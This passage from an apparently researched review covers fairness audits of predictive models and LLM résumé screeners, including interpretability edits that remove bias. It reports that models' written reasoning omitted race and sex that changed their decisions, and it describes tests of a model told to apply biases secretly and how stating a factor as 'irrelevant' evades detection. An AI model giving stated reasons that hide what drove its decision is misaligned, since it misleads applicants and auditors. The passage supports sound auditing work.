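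Participants saw only five inputs, including sex, and some called even the fairer model discriminatory because it included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants judged both models discriminatory. The study therefore shows that people react to a visible protected attribute, but it provides little evidence on whether they would notice a hidden one.

More information can increase people's trust in a model without improving their understanding of it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people reviewed a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some participants also received information that was accurate but irrelevant to whether the model was fair. Those who received the most of this information agreed with the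 model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and they trusted it more than those who received the least. Nobody worked out the model's rule, and even in the group with the least information, only 12 of 28 people raised concerns about race or gender.

The two studies are consistent if the effect of an explanation depends on whether it shows the model's reliance on the protected attribute. Kaufman and colleagues' charts generally showed this, so readers who understood them could see the bias. Correll and colleagues' extra information made the model look more credible without exposing the rule. Developers can also deliberately design explanations to hide bias, so an auditor should not rely on explanations the developer supplies.

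### When the explanation shows only a proxy

Many lawful models don't receive the protected attribute, so their explanations can show only proxies for it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. The profiles and the model included gender for some participants, while for others they included the applicant's university as a proxy instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. The model predicted on-time repayment for 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.67.

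Participants who saw an explanation that showed gender rated the model as less fair than did participants who saw its advice without an explanation. Explanations that showed only the university had no significant effect on fairness ratings. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", as if the model's penalty reflected the school's quality.

In both situations, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who saw only the model's advice, which made their decisions less fair. Even those who recognised the gender bias followed the model more closely. Explanations also improved measured accuracy, but this is not very reassuring, because Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid late more often. Participants who adopted the model's bias were therefore more likely to be counted as correct.

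In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 people decided whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. Six were wrong, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Only the explanation varied. One group saw gender-related words highlighted, such as pronouns, another saw job-related words highlighted, such as "research", and a third saw no highlighting.

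People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the system as less fair than those who saw job-related words highlighted, and overrode it more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas article about the study, puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points. The extra overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of highlighting improved overall accuracy. But highlighting gendered words reduced the difference in error rates between men and women, while highlighting job-related words increased it.

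The design of the experiment helps to explain how fairness could improve without accuracy improving. Twelve of the 14 recommendations followed gender stereotypes, and half of those were wrong. If a participant overrode a fifth of the stereotyped recommendations at random, they would on average correct as many mistakes as they created. The error rate would fall from 75% to 60% for female professors and rise from 0 to 20% for male professors. The gap would shrink from 75 to 40 percentage points because the mistakes would be spread more evenly. If most stereotyped recommendations had been correct, the same behaviour would have reduced accuracy.

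Job-related highlighting is closer to what most auditors will see, because developers usually remove obvious references to gender. This highlighting made the system appear fairer even though the recommendations were identical.

### Telling readers about the bias

Another approach is to tell readers about the bias. Halfway through their experiment, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones women mostly attend. Without explanations of individual decisions, learning this about the universities made people more likely to call the model unfair but did not significantly change gender parity in their decisions. With explanations, participants who saw universities then accepted more women, and their accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

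The disclosures mainly undid harm that the explanations had caused. People who received both explanations and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who received neither. Everyone received some form of disclosure between the two rounds, so practice might also account for part of the improvement.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result from 48 people who made parole decisions. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so criminal history could not explain any difference in decisions between the groups. In varying order, each participant worked alone, with an AI system's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the system's ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias when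 they had the recommendations and chart than when they worked alone.

Much of that improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between groups. Adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone did. The bias figures were randomly generated, not measured from a real model, so participants could not have used them to correct an actual bias. The chart may simply have reminded them to be fair, which a written instruction might do just as well.

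## Language models that screen job applicants: stated reasons and internal representations

In most of the experiments with readers, researchers or separate software supplied the explanations, but a language model can write its own. Employers now use language models to read résumés and recommend whom to interview, and these models can generate reasons in plain language. Those reasons can leave out race and sex even when changing the applicant's name changes the decision. Researchers have therefore also looked for bias in the models' internal calculations and tried to remove it there.

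### Auditing a model that reads text

A credit model receives a fixed list of inputs, so an auditor can measure how much each one contributed to a decision. A language model instead receives a prompt, which might contain the employer's instructions, a job description and a résumé. This text is split into tokens (words or parts of words), and none is labelled "sex" or "years of experience". An auditor can calculate an attribution for each token, but still has to find out what a word such as a college's name indicates about the applicant.

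Counterfactual tests still work, because the auditor can change a name and rerun the prompt. There are also two new sources of evidence. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which an auditor can read with query access alone. The other is the long list of numbers, called activations, that the model holds for each token. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and altering these numbers, each layer of the model adds to the list it receives:

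new activations = old activations + information from other tokens + further processing of this token

Concepts often correspond to directions in a language model's activations. If the activations for texts about men and texts about women differ consistently along one direction, a researcher can measure a résumé's position along that direction and change it.

### Gaps that return with realistic details

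Early tests suggested that employers could prevent bias simply by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this worked in more realistic conditions. They took 111 résumés of information-technology workers and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

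1. a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
2. a stern warning not to discriminate for or against any group;
3. advice to check for unnecessary requirements that might exclude protected groups;
4. a long statement on equal opportunity, which also warns against favouring disadvantaged groups.

With a short prompt, the instructions worked, and the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates, averaged over all four, was never more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for white candidates when the company was Meta and the model answered only yes or no.

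| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemma-3 12B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal reminder | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| 2. Stern warning | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| 3. Unnecessary requirements | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 14.9 |
| 4. Equal opportunity | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 13.0 |

No instruction worked best for every model. The legal reminder nearly eliminated the gap for GPT-4o, but Mistral still selected 44.1% of the Black candidates and 29.7% of the white ones for interviews, a gap of 14.4 points. The adverse impact ratio for white candidates was therefore 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so a gap in this direction can also be unlawful.

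Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, although the gaps between the sexes were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases in Meta's text about welcoming people from varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged these preferences, but the gaps stayed about as large.

Part of the increase probably arose because Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt, so few were close enough to the threshold for a small advantage to matter. An audit with such a high acceptance rate is a weak test for bias. With Meta's details, Mistral accepted 40%. If candidates' scores followed a normal distribution, the same advantage would produce a gap about 1.8 times as large at the lower acceptance rate. Mistral's average gap grew nearly sixfold, from 2.0 to 11.6 points, so the details must have done more than make the model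 stricter.

#### Race inferred from a college

Many employers remove names from résumés before screening. To test whether this is enough, Karvonen and Marks added a line to nameless résumés saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are white (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included details about Meta, all four open models tested gave candidates from the historically Black colleges higher interview rates, by 2.3 to 7.6 percentage points on average.

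A college also indicates prestige and location, and Morehouse is a men's college, so the gap alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. Better evidence came from the internal edit described below, which Karvonen and Marks built to neutralise race using separate texts unrelated to these colleges. It reduced the two largest gaps from 7.6 points to about 1 and 2 points. This comes closer to showing proxy use than the tests of Upstart's lending model did, because the researchers changed the model's representation of race and left the college on the résumé. The edit overshot in Gemma-3 12B, where the remaining 2-point gap favoured Georgetown and Emory.

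### Reasons that omit race

Asking the models for reasons before the decision had mixed effects. The table shows the advantage of Black candidates, averaged across the four instructions. The tests with reasoning used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the newer Claude Sonnet 4, so the figures for Claude are not fully comparable.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, yes or no | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
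| Meta's details, yes or no | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Meta's details, with reasoning | 2.4 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Meta's details, with reasoning, top 10% only | 7.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 |

Reasoning seemed to remove most of the bias until the prompt told the model to accept only outstanding candidates. Other studies also found that asking for reasons does not reliably reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle cultural markers. Asking for reasons reduced bias in some models and increased it in others. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found no consistent benefit in models from 2023 and 2024, but asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Most of those models were more willing to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, so an audit of hiring decisions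 alone would have missed the difference in pay.

Reading the models' reasoning would probably not have alerted a recruiter to the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any mention of race or gender in the conditions with a significant gap. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained specifically to reason. In this test, its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the reasoning never acknowledged either.

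One of these résumés described an IT specialist with about 20 years of military experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model described the candidate's skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths but described the military background as a poor fit for a technology company and recommended rejection. Both explanations criticised the résumé's format. Either would seem reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one.

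This does not mean that the model was deliberately hiding anything. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable for difficult problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. A hiring decision requires no such steps, and almost any résumé can support a plausible case for or against the applicant. In an exploratory analysis, they found signs of race- and gender-related features in the later layers while the models produced neutral-sounding reasons. They treat this finding as tentative because they examined few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

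### Searching for unstated biases

Karvonen and Marks tested for biases they already suspected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search by using other language models to propose and test possible biases. The researchers looked for any factor that influences a model's decisions but does not appear as a justification in its reasoning.

1. **Propose.** The software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests factors that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's sex or the formality of the writing. It never sees the decisions of the model under test.
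2. **Vary.** A language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor strengthened and one with it weakened or removed. Another model discards factors whose edits also change something else. This eliminated 42% of the proposals.
3. **Check the reasoning.** The software drops any factor that the tested model already gives as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
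4. **Test.** The tested model judges both versions of a small batch of applications. The batches grow until the evidence for a factor is strong enough or further testing looks pointless. The software also drops the factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The statistical test, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the two versions led to different decisions. Let b be the number accepted only with the factor strengthened, and c the number accepted only with it weakened. The usual statistic is

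(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose the decision changes in 60 of 1,000 pairs, with b = 42 and c = 18. The gap in acceptance rates is 2.4 percentage points and the statistic is 8.8, a result that chance would produce about 0.3% of the time. This is below the usual 5% limit for significance, but the method divides that limit by the number of factors to correct for testing many of them. With 100 factors the limit is 0.05%, so the software would not report this factor.

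Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Task | Applications | Sex | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Five models favoured women | Five favoured Black candidates | One favoured Spanish speakers |
| Loans | 2,500 | Five favoured women | Two favoured minority applicants | Three favoured better English, two favoured formal writing |
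| University admissions | 1,500 | Three favoured women | Four favoured minority applicants | None |

The gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. About a third of them had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so the individual findings are less certain than the overall pattern. The hiring gaps were smaller than most of those Karvonen and Marks found in yes-or-no answers, which fits their result that reasoning can reduce bias.

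The preferences for good English and formal writing are the most useful discoveries, because an auditor working from a list of protected attributes might not have tested for them. They could disadvantage immigrants, but an auditor cannot tell from the search whether they are proxies for a protected attribute.

A model's reasoning sometimes mentions a bias that is classed as "unstated". Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for loan applications was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion instead of the majority one. When this change altered the decision, the reasoning cited religion 12.4% of the time. In one case where it didn't, the reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as prohibitive in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

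#### A model that mentions race openly

The search found few unstated biases in Grok 4.1 Fast, but this probably doesn't mean the model was less biased. The search drops factors that a model cites often, and Grok cited a race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions, Grok's reasoning sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, while in loan decisions it noted the background and called it irrelevant.

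Under the study's definition, dismissing a factor in this way counts as stating it. A model could therefore escape detection by writing that race is irrelevant, even if race affected its decision. An auditor can catch such cases by reporting the gap in decisions for every factor and treating the model's stated reasoning as separate information.

To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to apply biases either secretly or openly. The search detected 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. It missed six because the software mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the bias. These tests show that the search can find a bias once it has proposed the right factor, but they don't measure how many factors it fails to propose.

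### Editing the model's representation of race and sex

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise race and sex inside the model. Their method finds the direction in the activations that distinguishes two groups, then moves every applicant's activations to the same point along it. To find the direction, they used short artificial texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, in which names or explicit statements indicated each person's race and sex. They did both steps separately for each layer.

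**Average activations.** They ran the texts through the model and averaged the activations h(x) for each group, over all the tokens:

r₊ = E[ h(x) | first group]

r₋ = E[ h(x) | second group]

**The whitened difference.** They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its usual spread, σ, so that numbers that always vary widely would not dominate. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. They then scaled the result to a length of 1:

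d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

u = d / ‖d‖

**The midpoint.** A text's position along the direction is the dot product ⟨v, u⟩, found by multiplying the matching numbers in v and u and adding the results. The target is halfway between the positions of the two group averages:

b = ½ ( ⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩ )

**The shift.** When the model reads a résumé, the software moves the activations v of every token to the midpoint, for race and for sex:

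v′ = v − Σ ( ⟨v, u⟩ − b ) u

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token, with spreads of 2 and 1. The group averages are (8, 5) and (2, 1), so the difference between them is (6, 4). Dividing by the spreads gives (3, 4), and scaling to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 8.8 and 2.0 along this direction, so the midpoint is 5.4.

| Applicant | Activations before | Position before | Activations after | Position after |
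|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 6) | 9.0 | (4.84, 3.12) | 5.4 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (2.92, 4.56) | 5.4 |

The model's representations of the applicants still differ in directions perpendicular to this one, which might contain information about their skills. The software processes every résumé in the same way, so it never needs an applicant's race or sex as input.

The edit does not remove all information about race, however. In the example, the two group averages move to (5.96, 2.28) and (4.04, 3.72), which are closer together but not identical. Dividing by the spreads tilted the direction slightly, so moving along it can't close the whole distance. A probe might still tell the groups apart, and auditors have to judge the edit by its effect on decisions.

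#### Remaining bias and side effects

Karvonen and Marks could test the edit only on open models, whose internals anyone can modify. The table shows the race gap in percentage points when the prompt includes details about Meta, and the drop in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Average gap, before and after | Largest gap under one instruction, before and after | Loss on MMLU |
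|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 to 0.5 | 3.5 to 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 to 0.5 | 4.5 to 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 to 0.2 | 12.6 to 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 to 0.6 | 14.9 to 3.2 | 0.1 |

The paper reports that the remaining bias was always below 2.5 points, but this refers to averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. The largest remaining gap under a single instruction was 5.4 points in favour of women, for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, the gap between the sexes under that instruction was only 3.6 points. Even so, the edit reduced the race gaps far more consistently than any of the written instructions did.

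The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of all candidates after it. Mistral's overall rate fell to 33%, slightly below its previous rate for white candidates. Removing bias would normally bring the two groups' rates together somewhere between their old values, so the edit must also have altered something else that affects the models' decisions, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. With the short prompt, where there was little bias to correct, overall acceptance rates changed by less than 2 percentage points.

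The experiment did not include data on which candidates were suitable, so it is unclear whether the edited models made better or worse choices. MMLU does not test the ability to judge a résumé, so an employer would need to test this before using the method.

### Removing bias without erasing knowledge

A model sometimes needs to recognise demographic information, for example to translate a name or report hiring figures by sex. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether a researcher can remove stereotypes without damaging this ability. They asked Gemma-2 9B to match names with races and genders, which requires knowledge, and to match professions with the same categories, which invites stereotypes. They also asked it to match professions with education levels.

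The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature represents one recognisable concept. They set the 100 most relevant features in each layer to zero. They selected these features either by attribution, which estimates how much each feature raises the probability of the model's answer, or by correlation, which identifies features that are active whenever a particular group is present.

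To measure bias, they compared the model's answers with a reference distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / R(c) )

P(c) is the share of answers in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. The reference is an equal split for race and gender, and official US statistics for education. A value of zero means the answers match the reference exactly.

| Features removed | Change in bias | Change in accuracy on names |
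|---|---|---|
| Gender, chosen by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, chosen by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education, chosen by attribution | +75.5% | Not applicable |
| Education, chosen by correlation | −30.7% | Not applicable |

Removing features reduced race and gender stereotypes and barely affected the model's recognition of names. The important features mostly responded to formal or technical language, not explicit references to a group, which may explain why removing them did little damage. For education, the same technique made the model answer "bachelor's degree" for nearly everything. For race, removing only the features that both methods had selected could increase the bias by more than 95%.

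The effect on racial bias also varied by profession. Bias fell on average, including for engineers and developers, but rose for janitors and carpenters. An employer who tested such an edit only on technical jobs could therefore increase bias in other jobs without noticing.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* suggests that knowledge and stereotypes are partly separate inside the model, but its matching tasks are much simpler than judging a résumé. Karvonen and Marks tested realistic hiring decisions but, unlike that paper, did not check whether the edited models could still recognise race and sex when a task required it.

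#### Bias that moves after fine-tuning

Employers and software vendors often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own material. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning can change which parts of a model produce its bias. They measured the importance of each connection between components in GPT-2 and Llama-2 by estimating how much the bias would change if that connection carried signals from an altered sentence, such as one with "Emirati" in place of "Afghan".

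Fine-tuning changed which connections were important, even when the new material was Shakespeare, unrelated to the test sentences. For nationality, adding an introductory phrase to the sentence changed most of the important connections. An auditor who locates a bias in one version of a model would have to repeat the search after every update. The lists of drivers from the credit tools likewise applied to only one model.

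The connections also served other purposes. Disrupting them in the smaller GPT-2 model reduced one measure of nationality bias by 36%, but performance on two ordinary language tasks fell by 20% and 23%. In Llama-2, one version of the test reduced bias by 35% with almost no loss in performance, while other versions lowered performance by up to 7%. GPT-2 and Llama-2 are very old by the standards of the field, so these figures are a poor guide to how much performance a current model would lose.

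Directions may be more stable than individual connections. Karvonen and Marks found their direction in artificial texts, and it still worked on real résumés with different prompts. But they did not test it after fine-tuning, the situation a vendor would face.

### Newer models

Newer generations have since replaced the commercial models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Later audits suggest that the size and even the direction of the bias can change between generations.

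Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with large US employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. The comparison between generations relies on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also required one-word answers and switched reasoning off, so employers who allow reasoning may get different results.

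The change may come from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human norms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this stage. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Across all 20 post-trained models in the study, women were selected 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

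These percentages exaggerate the change, because before post-training the models hardly responded to anything in a candidate's profile. The weight they gave to qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, race and sex therefore became only somewhat more important, and disability became less important. The disability penalty is still a useful finding because Karvonen and Marks did not test for it. In one model's public training data, Wang and colleagues found fewer examples arguing for equal treatment of disabled people than of women or racial minorities. After post-training, the model's internal representation of disability also shifted in a less favourable direction than its representations of gender and race.

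*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, by having them score 572 CVs from 0 to 100 for jobs in 11 occupations. Adding a name or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin had no statistically significant effect on scores or rankings. The largest average difference in score between groups was about a third of a point.

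Rerunning the models on identical CVs made much more difference. On average, a single run left out 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlists and 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. This complicates the counterfactual test for an individual, because a rejected woman's CV that succeeds under a man's name might also have succeeded on a rerun under her own. To show that sex made the difference, an auditor would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each succeeds. Similarly, some of the changes in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on 63 résumés may have been chance, although the overall gap is good evidence of bias.

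Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any reasons. Its scores barely changed between runs, so the test could detect very small biases of up to 0.37 points out of 100. JEV was also 24 to 33 times faster than the two GPT models and much cheaper. An employer who chose it for these advantages would leave auditors no chain of thought to read, so they would have to rely entirely on changing the inputs.

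The results for the GPT-6 models are encouraging, but they do not show that the problem Karvonen and Marks found has gone away. The models assessed each CV against seven fixed criteria, which leaves less room for bias than a yes-or-no decision. The study also did not test different company descriptions or instructions to accept only exceptional candidates, the changes that brought the gaps back in the older models.
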